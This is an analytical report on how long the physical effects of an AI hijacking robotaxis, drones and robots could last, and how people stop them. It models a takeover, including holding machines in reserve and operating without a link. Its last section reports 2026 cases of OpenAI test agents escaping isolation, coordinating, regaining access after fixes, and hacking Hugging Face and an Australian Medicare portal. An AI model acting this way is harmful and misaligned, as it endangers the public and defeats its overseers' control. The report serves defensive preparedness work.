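Many of the cars with charge left drove off by themselves once traffic thinned, according to CafeF's *Một loạt taxi tự lái Waymo đồng loạt 'đứng hình' giữa phố*, but those with empty batteries had to wait for a tow. Waymo's roadside crew cleared some cars and tow trucks took others. City officials said the trucks took hours to arrive because they had to get through the same congestion, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*.

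One disabled car can hold up working ones. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a disabled Waymo at a junction near the Presidio, with a line of other robotaxis waiting behind it instead of driving around. Human drivers slowly realized that the line wasn't going to move and overtook the cars one at a time. The waiting robotaxis were still using power. Many people in the area lost mobile service that night, and the autonomous-vehicle researcher Phil Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without a connection can't get remote help.

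Loss of power therefore stops everything a hijacked machine is actively doing, but makes a blockage last longer. During the December blackout, nearly all of the stalled cars moved once Waymo's staff answered them, but a car with a flat battery can't respond to commands from its owner or an intruder. If an operator waited for a hijacked fleet to run out of power, the danger of collisions would end, but the operator would have more cars to tow.

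### The work behind a fleet

Robotaxis still need people to look after them, most often to charge them. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo describes both the Jaguar and its newer model, the Ojai, as all-electric, so every car in its driverless service there has to charge about once a day if it runs for long hours. Waymo has relied on depot staff to plug the cars in.

Several companies have developed ways to recharge vehicles without staff. Tesla unveiled its Cybercab in 2024 as a robotaxi that would charge wirelessly from a pad on the ground. The Dutch company Rocsys makes a robot arm that plugs in parked vehicles. In China, the carmaker Nio runs a large network of stations where machinery replaces a car's empty battery in a few minutes, and Baidu designed its RT6 robotaxi for battery swapping too. Automatic charging works, but it's unclear how many robotaxis routinely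 recharge without staff.

Robotaxis also need people for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open, because the car can't leave until it is shut. TechCrunch reported in February 2026 that Waymo was paying delivery drivers in Atlanta to close doors, and that one driver's offer was $6.25 for the trip and another $5 once the door was shut. Powered doors solve the problem, and Waymo has said that its future cars will close their own. An intruder controlling today's cars would have nobody to close the doors, so a single open door could strand a car with a nearly full battery.

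Waymo's robotaxis have small wipers and washers that clear rain and light dirt from some of their sensors, but a person has to remove thick mud or a sticker. The washers also run out of fluid. Tesla showed a promotional video of a robot arm cleaning the inside of a Cybercab, but that isn't evidence that depots use one. A dirty interior wouldn't matter to an intruder, because the car could still drive.

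Tyres last much longer than a charge. Assuming a set lasts 50,000 kilometres, a car that drives 270 kilometres a day will need new ones after about six months. Punctures can happen at any time, and robotaxi fleets still depend on mechanics to change wheels, although a few workshops have tried using robots. Lee's view that maintenance slows the spread of robots applies here, but charging would limit a hijacked fleet first. Wear would matter only if the intruder had already kept the cars charged for weeks.

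Drones are further ahead because some can recharge themselves at a dock, while an ordinary camera drone needs somebody to replace its battery after every flight. DJI says that its Dock 3 can charge a drone from 15% to 95% in 27 minutes and that the drone can fly for up to 54 minutes on a full battery. Using 80% of the battery gives about 43 minutes of flight, so a cycle of flying and charging takes 70 minutes and the drone could fly for about 60% of the day. If the battery lasts 400 charges, another assumption, it would wear out in about three weeks of continuous use. Bad weather, worn propellers or a fault in the dock could stop the flights much sooner. The drone's range is also limited because it has to keep returning to the same dock.

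Home robots need even less attention. Many robot vacuums return to a dock to charge and empty their dust into a larger bin, and some wash their own mops. Their owners still change the bags and free the robots from cables and socks. In 2025, the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid robot that can replace its own battery in about three minutes. Somebody still has to install the battery-swapping station, supply it with electricity and repair the robot when it falls.

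Nobody has automated the recovery of stuck vehicles on public roads. The job takes a truck, a driver and often a police officer to hold back traffic. SFCTA reports that at a hearing after the December blackout, San Francisco officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on firefighters and other first responders to remove its disabled cars. The officials wanted those responders to concentrate on emergencies.

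In 2026, the machines that need the least human help can generally do the least physical damage. A docked drone or a robot vacuum can keep going for weeks, but neither can hit anyone with the force of a car. Robotaxis can, but most still need a person every day. Automatic charging could remove the most frequent human task, plugging in the car, within a few years. The car would still depend on its depot, because the charger needs electricity and the company can switch it off.

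### How a power cut shortens the life of an electric fleet

A power cut stops the chargers, so every electric vehicle has only the energy already in its battery. Charge levels vary across a fleet because some cars have just charged and others are about to. If the levels were spread evenly between 20% and 100% and all the cars drove continuously at 6 kilowatts, the first would stop after less than three hours, half would have stopped after eight, and the last would stop after about 13. An intruder would therefore have fewer working cars as the day went on, and more dead ones would be left in the road.

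Backup power could keep only some of the cars going. If Waymo's roughly 1,200 cars around San Francisco each used 80 kilowatt-hours a day, the fleet would need 96,000 kilowatt-hours a day, or a constant 4,000 kilowatts. More than 3,000 average American homes use about that much. A few depots could have large batteries or generators, but a fleet of that size depends on the public grid. Drone docks also depend on the grid. Some have a backup battery, but it runs the dock for a few hours and doesn't recharge the drone.

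The cars might stop before their batteries were empty. Mobile-phone masts usually have backup power, but often for only a few hours. An intruder who steered the cars through the mobile network would lose contact with them when the masts failed. Traffic lights without power would also hold the cars in queues, where they would keep using charge. Petrol vehicles could still run on the fuel in their tanks, but most filling stations can't pump more without electricity.

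A power cut would matter most where hijacked cars charged automatically, or where staff kept charging them, unaware of the hijacking. It would matter less if the fleet's owner had already noticed, because depot staff would stop plugging the cars in anyway. An AI that attacked the electricity supply to cause confusion would therefore shorten the time its own vehicles and docked drones could keep running, and it might need the same electricity for the computers it ran on.

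The durations below are for machines that start fully charged and that nobody shuts down, removes or repairs. The only exception is surveillance by a machine that its owner keeps charging.

| Use | Active or passive | Energy need | Likely duration if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Active until impact; the wreck is passive | About 0.3 kWh for each kilometre driven to reach it | Seconds for the impact; the wreck stays until somebody moves it |
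| Road blocking | Passive | None once the car has stopped | Indefinite, even with an empty battery |
| Drone flight | Active | About 115 W throughout | About half an hour; repeated flights for days or weeks from a working dock |
| Surveillance | Active | A few watts to report a location; about 2 kW for a robotaxi with its driving system on | About 40 hours for a standing robotaxi; months or years for a machine that its owner keeps charging |

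## How people stop, remove and repair hijacked machines

People would intervene long before most of those batteries ran out. Someone standing next to a hijacked machine may be able to stop it within minutes, while a software repair can take months to reach every affected machine. Police and tow crews, the company that runs the fleet, regulators, and the mobile-phone carriers that connect the machines fall in between, listed from fastest to slowest. This order is only rough, because an organisation that can act in an hour may take weeks to decide to do so.

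### People at the scene

The owner of a household robot can usually end a hijacking by switching the robot off. The father in Minnesota whose vacuum shouted abuse first changed its password and restarted it, but it soon began to move again. He then put it in the garage and never turned it back on.

A stalled robotaxi is harder to deal with. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing about the December blackout, describes the routine the city's firefighters follow. They first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company's staff through a speaker and microphone on the outside of the car. If the staff can't move the car remotely, they can release control to a firefighter, who drives it out of the way.

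Removing a vehicle that blocks a road can be quick. The first fire crew reached the burning substation two minutes after the call and found a Waymo in the way. Clearing it took several minutes, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company magazine investigation. City records list at least four cases that day in which emergency workers moved a robotaxi themselves, while Waymo knows of two.

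The routine failed when nobody at Waymo answered. At 5:43 p.m. a dispatcher called the company about a car blocking a fire engine's route to another fire, and was still on hold ten minutes later. The city's dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on such calls, most of it waiting. They were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, the large majority of them unrelated to robotaxis. A hijacking could cause worse delays, because the staff who eventually answered might not have control of the car to hand over.

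People can also disable a robotaxi by force. During protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, demonstrators smashed and burned at least six Waymos, according to Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. A robotaxi can't stop a crowd from wrecking it, which is another reason to doubt that a fleet of them could keep control of a street.

Approaching a moving car is more dangerous. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) describes a Waymo that tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars weave slowly across a motorway to hold traffic back. The police contained the Waymo, but its collision-avoidance software was still working. A car that an intruder could steer freely might have hit a patrol car.

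### Police and tow crews

In Wuhan, traffic officers arrived with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 p.m., two hours after the first calls to the police, and escorted one passenger from his car off the elevated road, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. A woman in another car waited an hour and a half for a company specialist who never came, and passing traffic police rescued her. She said her car stopped soon after 8:40 p.m., so the trouble may have begun some minutes before anyone called the police.

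Getting the passengers out leaves the cars in the road. If *N* is the number of vehicles, *m* the minutes that each one takes and *c* the number of crews, the time needed to remove them all is

T = N × m / c

Neither San Francisco nor Wuhan has published how many tow crews worked or how long they took per car, so the inputs here are assumptions. The first is that ten crews work around the clock. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, puts the average robotaxi delay in San Francisco at about 20 minutes, according to GSMinfo. Most of those delays end without a tow, so 20 minutes suits a car that a worker can drive away. For a tow, the assumed time is 45 minutes on open roads and 90 on blocked ones, including the trip to the car, loading it, unloading it elsewhere and the trip back.

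| Situation | Minutes per vehicle | 100 vehicles | 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker can drive the car away | 20 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 33 hours |
| Tow on open roads | 45 | 7.5 hours | 75 hours |
| Tow on blocked roads | 90 | 15 hours | 150 hours |

After the San Francisco blackout, people had to fetch 63 cars. Ten crews spending 45 minutes on each car would have needed a little under five hours, which fits the tow operators' accounts of working for hours. The same crews would have needed about 62 hours to fetch all 829 cars in the affected area.

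The minutes needed per vehicle, which the formula treats as fixed, rise with the number of stalled cars, because the trucks have to drive through the jam they have come to clear. Stalled cars also bunch together. A quarter of the robotaxi incidents reported to the city during the blackout involved more than one car, and GSMinfo describes six Waymos blocking a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocking a road at Alamo Square. Crews have to clear such a cluster from the edge inwards. Bryant Walker Smith has called for emergency plans that account for retrieval crews being overwhelmed and communications being lost at the same time.

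Crews clear cars faster as roads reopen. If ten crews cleared 1,000 cars and the time per car fell steadily from 90 minutes to 45, averaging 67.5, the job would take about 112 hours, or nearly five days. Fifty crews on open roads could do it in 15 hours, but they would need fifty trucks, somewhere to put the cars, and probably police to hold back traffic.

Ambulances can start moving again before a city has removed every car. If a fifth of the 1,000 cars stood on routes to hospitals and fire stations, ten crews taking 45 minutes per car could remove those first in about 15 hours. Pushing them to the kerb would be quicker. If someone knows where the cars are and which to clear first, 75 hours is therefore a better estimate of how long the city would take to return to normal than of how long the emergency would last.

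### The company suspends its service

Unlike a tow crew, a fleet operator can affect every car at once. On the evening of the blackout, Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests for remote help surged. Philip Koopman told Fortune that the company should have suspended it as soon as its cars began having trouble. He blamed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars.

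The suspension didn't clear the streets. Reports of robotaxi incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. The city counted 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, Waymos blocked public transport, and one bus or tram lost 41 minutes. SFMTA believes these numbers are far too low, because its staff were busy keeping the network running and reported many incidents only by word of mouth.

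Suspending bookings would stop an intruder who was misusing the booking system, as in Moscow, but not one who could command the cars directly. In that case, the company needs a stop command that still works and that the intruder can't reverse. Stopping every car where it is will block roads. The company would probably accept that if cars were hitting people, but if they were only driving to the wrong addresses, letting them park might do less harm.

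Deciding to suspend a fleet can take longer than suspending it. A hijacking might at first look like a software fault or heavy traffic, and a company loses money whenever it stops its fleet. Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic signals, and it told the utilities regulator that it has incident managers on duty day and night. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that a Waymo representative at the March hearing promised to keep a line of communication open throughout large events. There is some reason for scepticism, because in June 2025, six months before the blackout, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to the same hotline, and an effective response came only after the mayor sent a text message.

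Waymo now suspends service for smaller problems. In November 2026 it paused service in San Francisco at about 11 a.m. on a day of heavy rain, after some of its cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

### Regulators order the cars off the road

A regulator's order can take effect immediately, but regulators are often slow to issue one. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. The DMV said Cruise hadn't at first shown it the footage of the car dragging her, but Cruise disputed this. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide.

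The DMV acted again in November 2026, barring Waymo from California's freeways. Hogan reports that the DMV cited a series of incidents, including the one at the rolling roadblock. Within about a day, Waymo took its cars off freeways in every state. A state regulator can therefore influence operations nationwide, even though the United States has no federal law specifically on driverless cars. Gioino notes that bills to create one failed in 2017 and 2021, and that the latest was still a draft in May 2026.

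Orders like these work because companies obey them. An intruder wouldn't, so during a hijacking an order would help mainly if the operator hesitated to stop its own fleet. It would matter more afterwards, when it could keep the cars parked until the regulator was satisfied that the intruder was gone.

### Cutting the connection

Mobile-phone carriers can block an intruder's route to a car without touching the car. FCA US (2015), the American arm of Fiat Chrysler, gave a chronology of the best-documented case to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In January 2014, a security test found that the radios in some Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles accepted commands from unauthenticated sources. The company's supplier began work on improvements at once, and some went into new cars in July 2014, but cars already on the road remained exposed.

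In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used the weakness to take over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a journalist was driving it. PBS reported that they could disable its transmission and, in some circumstances, cripple its brakes and control its steering. The carrier tested a block on the open connection in one market on 22 July and extended it nationwide the next day. Owners didn't have to do anything, and FCA US said the change removed the known risk of long-range hacking.

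The block took a day to roll out but came about 18 months after the company learned of the weakness. The company said it knew of no real attack, only research, which helps explain why it didn't act sooner. An attack on many cars at once would have given it a much stronger reason to hurry. But the carrier could close only the relevant connection in 2015 because researchers had already identified it. During an attack, engineers might have to choose between waiting for a diagnosis and cutting off every car.

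Cutting off a robotaxi fleet would also cause problems. A car that loses its connection may stop where it is, as the cars in Wuhan apparently did. The owner could no longer see where the car was or send it help, which would slow towing. An intruder who had already changed the car's driving software might no longer need the connection.

### Repairing the software

A patch fixes the weakness itself, but how quickly depends on where the weakness is. In Fiat Chrysler's case it was in the cars, and on 16 July 2015 the company released new software that owners could download or have a dealer install. A week later it turned the campaign into a safety recall of about 1.4 million vehicles. It also sent owners USB devices containing the software, and began notifying them of the recall on 25 August.

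FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) gives the number of vehicles repaired at each stage. The count includes some that turned out not to need the repair.

| Date of report | Vehicles repaired | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 98.6% |

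After nearly two years, about 19,000 vehicles were still unrepaired. A few thousand of those had been scrapped, stolen or exported, or had owners the company couldn't reach. The final repair rate is high for a repair that relied on the public, but if the carrier hadn't closed the connection first, an intruder with a working method would have had hundreds of thousands of targets for months.

When the flaw is on the manufacturer's computers, the company can fix it for every customer at once, and owners don't have to visit a dealer or install anything. In June 2024, Sam Curry and other independent researchers told Kia about a weakness in its web systems that let outsiders locate, unlock and start customers' cars. Kia had fixed it by August. That November, Curry and Shubham Shah found a similar weakness at Subaru that affected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan, and Subaru fixed it within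 24 hours of their report.

A company can usually end an intruder's access faster with a server-side fix, made on its own computers, than with a fix made in the cars. A server-side fix doesn't undo changes the intruder has already made to the cars, and it can't correct a flaw in the cars' software, so the company may then need to fix the cars too.

Over-the-air updates combine some advantages of the two, since they change a car's software without a trip to the dealer. But a faulty update can disable cars just as quickly as a good one can fix them. On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep's maker sent out an update that caused some Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids to lose power, in some cases while people were driving. Owners reported that their cars wouldn't run and had to be towed to a dealership, according to *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*.

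According to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), the company opened an investigation into the loss of power on 14 October, the day NHTSA called to report more than 200 complaints. Two days later the company decided that the fault was a safety defect, and on 17 October it recalled 24,238 vehicles. By then it had stopped the loss of power with a change on its own servers, but a permanent repair was still in development. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

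The Jeep episode shows that an update can stop ordinary cars in traffic, which their anti-theft functions can't do. It affected about 24,000 cars spread over a continent, far too few to block a city. The company caused it by accident, through its own update channel, and the investigation began four days after the update went out.

A patch may also fail to solve the problem. Waymo began updating its fleet within four days of the December blackout, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis* (2025). But after a robotaxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio in May 2026, the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and sent them new software, and another car later drove into a flooded road in Atlanta. Although recognising deep water is harder than closing an open connection, a company rushing out a patch during an attack could easily miss part of the weakness,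 and an intruder would be looking for what it had missed.

### When the intruder controls the updates

Everything so far assumes that the company can still send software to its machines. An intruder who controls the update channel could block the company's patch or replace it. The company might not know, because it learns which software the cars are running from messages they send, and the intruder could falsify those.

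Manufacturers protect the update channel with digital signatures. A signature is a code that any car can check, but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A car should refuse an update without a valid one. Companies can keep the key offline, require several employees to approve each release, and send new software to a few cars before the rest. Cars can also keep an older version to return to if the new one fails. These precautions also slow down emergency patches. If a company tests a patch on fifty cars for a day, the intruder has another day of access to the rest.

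If the company lost the channel, its staff would have to repair each machine by hand. The towing formula also gives the repair time. If a technician needed an hour to replace and check the software in one robotaxi, 20 technicians working around the clock would need 60 hours to repair Waymo's roughly 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, after tow crews had brought them in. A manufacturer with millions of private cars would face a repeat of the 2015 recall, except that owners couldn't safely drive to the dealer.

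The company's two fastest remedies also conflict, because disconnecting the cars to shut out the intruder blocks the over-the-air patch. If the cars stay connected to receive it, the intruder can keep sending commands. A separate emergency channel would help, but only if the intruder hadn't found it too.

### Officials rehearse a shutdown

A government facing attacks on many kinds of machines at once would first have to find out which machines to stop. RAND rehearsed this problem four times over two months beginning in spring 2025, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Vermeer, who led the RAND paper on hijacked robots, is a co-author, so the two works are not independent.

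Each exercise was a two-hour discussion in which players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In the first half, the players learned of a huge cyberattack of unknown origin on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The designers wrote 26 deaths in Los Angeles into the story to give the players a crisis to respond to, so the number is not an estimate of the harm such an attack would cause. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

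Fifty people took part in the four sessions. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven who had held senior posts, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth session was an official, while the third had only one.

In all four sessions, players doubted that the government could shut down such machines on a wide scale. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether anyone could switch off the dangerous ones and leave the rest running. Doing so would require a record of which machines were in use and where, and the cooperation of the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Some players wanted shutdown switches built into the hardware, in case the attacker had compromised the software. In two sessions, others worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

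Not knowing who was responsible also held the players back. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if an AI was acting alone, they wanted China's help to contain it, and they could hardly do both. They found some steps that made sense either way, including isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.

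The players also disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous machines. Others objected that people might wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. The players' ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Such a weapon could also disable the tow trucks, phones and ambulances that a city would need to deal with the stalled cars.

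Smith and colleagues report that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if a rogue AI was responsible. That conclusion depends heavily on the scenario, in which the AI had already spread through the world's networks before anyone identified it. The players' doubts about a targeted shutdown are more useful, because they came up in every session and concern what the government can do now. But nobody in the exercise tried to shut down a real fleet. Stopping Waymo's cars might take one phone call to a cooperative company, while finding and stopping a particular model of imported drone with thousands of separate owners would be much harder.

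Delays could also come earlier, when officials decide whether to declare an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI should trigger an emergency response. Without them, officials could lose hours arguing over whether a group of stalled taxis was a traffic problem or a national emergency.

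### The months after an attack

A stoppage can have consequences for months even when nobody blames an intruder. In April 2026, in response to the Wuhan stoppage, the Chinese government stopped issuing new robotaxi permits nationwide. Companies couldn't add cars to their fleets, begin new tests or expand to more cities, according to Gioino. Regulators also called for an industry-wide safety review, which finished in late June. By late July they were gradually issuing permits again, and one of the first allowed Momenta to run trials in Shenzhen, The Straits Times reported.

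The halt lasted about three months and applied even to companies whose cars hadn't failed. It restricted growth but didn't ground every fleet, so most robotaxis already operating in other cities could presumably keep running. Apollo Go's service in Wuhan stayed closed for about a month longer than the review took.

A confirmed hijacking would probably lead to stricter measures, since regulators would have to consider whether the same intruder was still inside other companies' systems. An AI that openly used a fleet would then probably lose access to it within hours or days, and other fleets would probably be parked or closely inspected for months. San Francisco has asked the state to require robotaxi operators to write plans for such emergencies, consult local agencies about them and rehearse them, with stricter demands on larger fleets.

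## Whether the force could outlast the AI's access

Hijacked machines would be most useful to an AI as a follow-on force if their effects outlasted its cyber access. A regulator can keep a fleet parked for months after a hijacking, but by then the intruder can no longer use it. Batteries, tow crews and software patches all limit the machines' effects, and a simple model can combine these limits.

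### A model of duration

An active effect, such as pursuit or filming, needs a machine that has energy, that still obeys the intruder and that nobody has taken away. It ends as soon as one of these conditions fails:

T(active) = min(T_energy, T_control, T_removal)

A passive effect, such as a blocked lane, only needs the machine to stay where it is:

T(passive) = T_removal

Suppose an intruder has fully charged robotaxis driving around a city, and the company locks the intruder out after three hours. The batteries could have lasted about 13 hours, but the intruder loses control of the cars first. If 1,000 of the cars are then standing in traffic, ten tow crews would need about 75 hours to remove them all, so the jam would last 25 times as long as the intruder's access.

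That is close to the worst case, because it assumes the company can't drive the cars away. Once the company shuts out the intruder, it may also regain control of its cars. More than 96% of Waymo's long stops during the San Francisco blackout ended with the car driving on by itself. If the same share of the 1,000 cars did so, about 40 would need a tow, and ten crews could remove those in three hours. The longer figure applies if the cars are damaged or out of power, or if the company won't risk restarting them because it can't tell what the intruder changed.

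| Effect | What ends it | Likely duration | Could it outlast the cyber window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | The impact; removal of the wreck | Seconds; hours or days for the wrecks | Only the wrecks and the injuries |
| Blocked roads | Removal | Hours for 100 cars, days for 1,000 | Yes |
| Drone flights | An empty battery or lost control | Half an hour; days or weeks from a working dock | By the rest of one flight at most |
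| Surveillance | Lost control, or an empty battery if nobody charges the machine | About 40 hours for an abandoned robotaxi; months or years for a machine in normal use | No, though the intruder keeps what it has recorded |

Airport closures don't fit either formula, because they end when managers decide the danger has passed. Fear of another flight prolonged the Gatwick closure, and it could keep a runway shut after an intruder had lost its drones, but the intruder couldn't control when the runway reopened.

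Active effects that need continuous commands can last only as long as the AI's access, however large the machines' batteries are. To keep its machines working for longer, the AI would need them to operate without its commands, or would need some that its opponents hadn't yet secured.

### Machines that carry on without a link

Cutting the connection stops an intruder from sending new commands, but a machine with enough onboard intelligence might keep following old ones until it ran out of energy or someone removed it. In the example above, the robotaxis could then drive for 13 hours instead of three, and a small drone could finish its half-hour flight.

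Many of today's machines aren't designed to continue a task after losing their connection. The Apollo Go cars in Wuhan apparently stopped when they lost theirs, and many camera drones fly back to their starting point when they lose the signal. An intruder would have to change that behaviour beforehand, which requires control of the driving or flight software. Robotaxis already drive themselves, so the main obstacle to using them this way is the company's security around that software.

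Even with that control, the extra ten hours would be less useful to the AI than they seem, because it couldn't reroute the cars around a road the police had closed, give them new orders when its plans changed, or call them off. An attacker who wants concessions has to be able to stop the harm in return, so an AI that had lost contact with its cars would have nothing to offer. Landmines also keep working after the army that laid them has left, but they can stay dangerous for decades, while a robotaxi stops within a day if nobody recharges it.

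### Machines held in reserve

An AI might also hold some machines back, so that it could act again after losing the ones it had used. Suppose it divides them into *k* groups and uses one group at a time, in waves. The first wave happens for certain. After each wave, the AI keeps its access to the remaining machines with probability *s*, and if it loses that access it never gets it back. The second wave then happens with probability *s*, the third with probability *s*², and so on. The expected number of waves is

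1 + s + s² + … + s^(k − 1) = (1 − s^k) / (1 − s)

For five waves and an even chance of keeping access each time, this is (1 − 0.03125) / 0.5, or about 1.9.

| Chance *s* of keeping access after a wave | Expected waves out of 5 | Chance that all 5 happen | Expected waves with unlimited groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2% | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 6% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 41% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 66% | 10 |

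When *s* is low, extra groups add almost nothing. At 0.5, even an unlimited number of groups would give only two waves on average. Holding machines back also makes the attack smaller. At the same *s*, an intruder with 1,000 cars in five groups of 200 would use about 390 on average before losing the rest. If the waves came a day apart, the last would come about a day after the first on average.

Nobody has measured *s* for hijacked vehicles, but visible use would probably lower it. When many cars are hijacked at once, the company can learn which models the intruder can reach, and its engineers have records to study. The company would also find it much harder to justify delaying a fix. The open connection in Fiat Chrysler's cars lasted about 18 months after a private test found it, but only days after the public demonstration on a Jeep.

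Fear of further waves would also work against the AI. Smith and colleagues report that players in all four of RAND's exercises wanted to know what similar attacks might follow in the coming days. This uncertainty pushed them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive steps that would themselves be disruptive. Officials who thought an intruder had more cars in reserve might ground every fleet in the country, including fleets it had never entered. Parked cars held in reserve are especially vulnerable to that decision because a company can just leave them parked.

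The AI would be more likely to keep its access if a few makers' machines shared the same flaw, for instance because the makers had bought the same component. A patch from the maker whose machines had misbehaved would not protect the other makers' machines. Those makers might not know they had the flaw, and would have to test their own fixes. The advantage would shrink once the component's supplier warned all its customers, or if the makers could block the AI's route on their own servers or through the mobile network without waiting for each machine to be patched.

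The calculation's simplifications could favour either side. It uses the same *s* after every wave, though the first wave would probably do most to alert people, and a flaw that survived the first search might be unusually hard to find. It also treats the loss of access as total, but a repair campaign reaches some machines before others, so a later wave might be smaller instead of failing altogether. The least certain assumption is that an AI stays out once it is locked out, and an incident in 2026 gives some reason to doubt it.

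### How long AI intruders went unnoticed in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing the agents' hacking skills in a computer environment it had meant to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to investigate. On 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, they concluded that OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible and began to contain them.

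When an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim reacted sooner than the developer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intrusion had spread through several internal systems over a weekend. By the time of publication, the company had closed the weakness and removed the intruder, but did not know whose AI it was. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between early on 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July. That period of about four and a half days is longer than a weekend, apparently because it includes preparations on other companies' systems. The last action came after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*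 (2026). iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed sources who say that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat.

In a hijacking, the robotaxi company would be in Hugging Face's position and the AI's developer in OpenAI's. The AI could therefore lose access to the fleet well before anyone knew which AI was responsible, and until it was identified, it might keep running and try another company. In OpenAI's case, stopping the AI also took longer than identifying it. OpenAI reports that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models by 23 July, but it found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

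The defenders may have been only part of the reason the July attack ended when it did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many ended then, but the attack might have lasted longer if they had continued.

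Hugging Face also used AI tools to raise the first alarm, and others to analyse the intruder's actions in hours, a job that the company says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models for the analysis, but they would not process the attack data, so it ran a freely available model on its own computers. A robotaxi company that had such tools ready might considerably shorten the time an intruder has. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

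In the weeks before the attack, agents regained access even after OpenAI had made fixes. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, they found a serious break-in on one of OpenAI's internal systems, took the system offline and made fixes over two days. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents began to reach the internet again through a different, previously unknown weakness. On 19 July, agents from another model regained high-level access to the system, helped by material that earlier agents had left behind.

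This suggests that a capable AI might get back in after a patch, which the reserve calculation rules out. But OpenAI was still running the agents and had restarted the tests inside its own network. A carmaker that had expelled an intruder wouldn't knowingly give it another computer. OpenAI's security leaders also hadn't realized in early July that the agents were communicating with one another, and a company whose cars had just hit people would have far stronger reasons to investigate further.

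The other case took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the breach 54 days later, on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson told the BBC OpenAI had learned of it during a review of "misaligned model activity". The Australian government hadn't noticed the breach, and its investigation will examine why its systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

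Discovering the breach didn't lead to a quick repair. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon, began checking the claim after the weekend and confirmed on 15 September that the weakness existed, almost three months after the breach. The agent hadn't been inside all that time, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had set up continuing access, but anyone who knew about the weakness could apparently still have used it.

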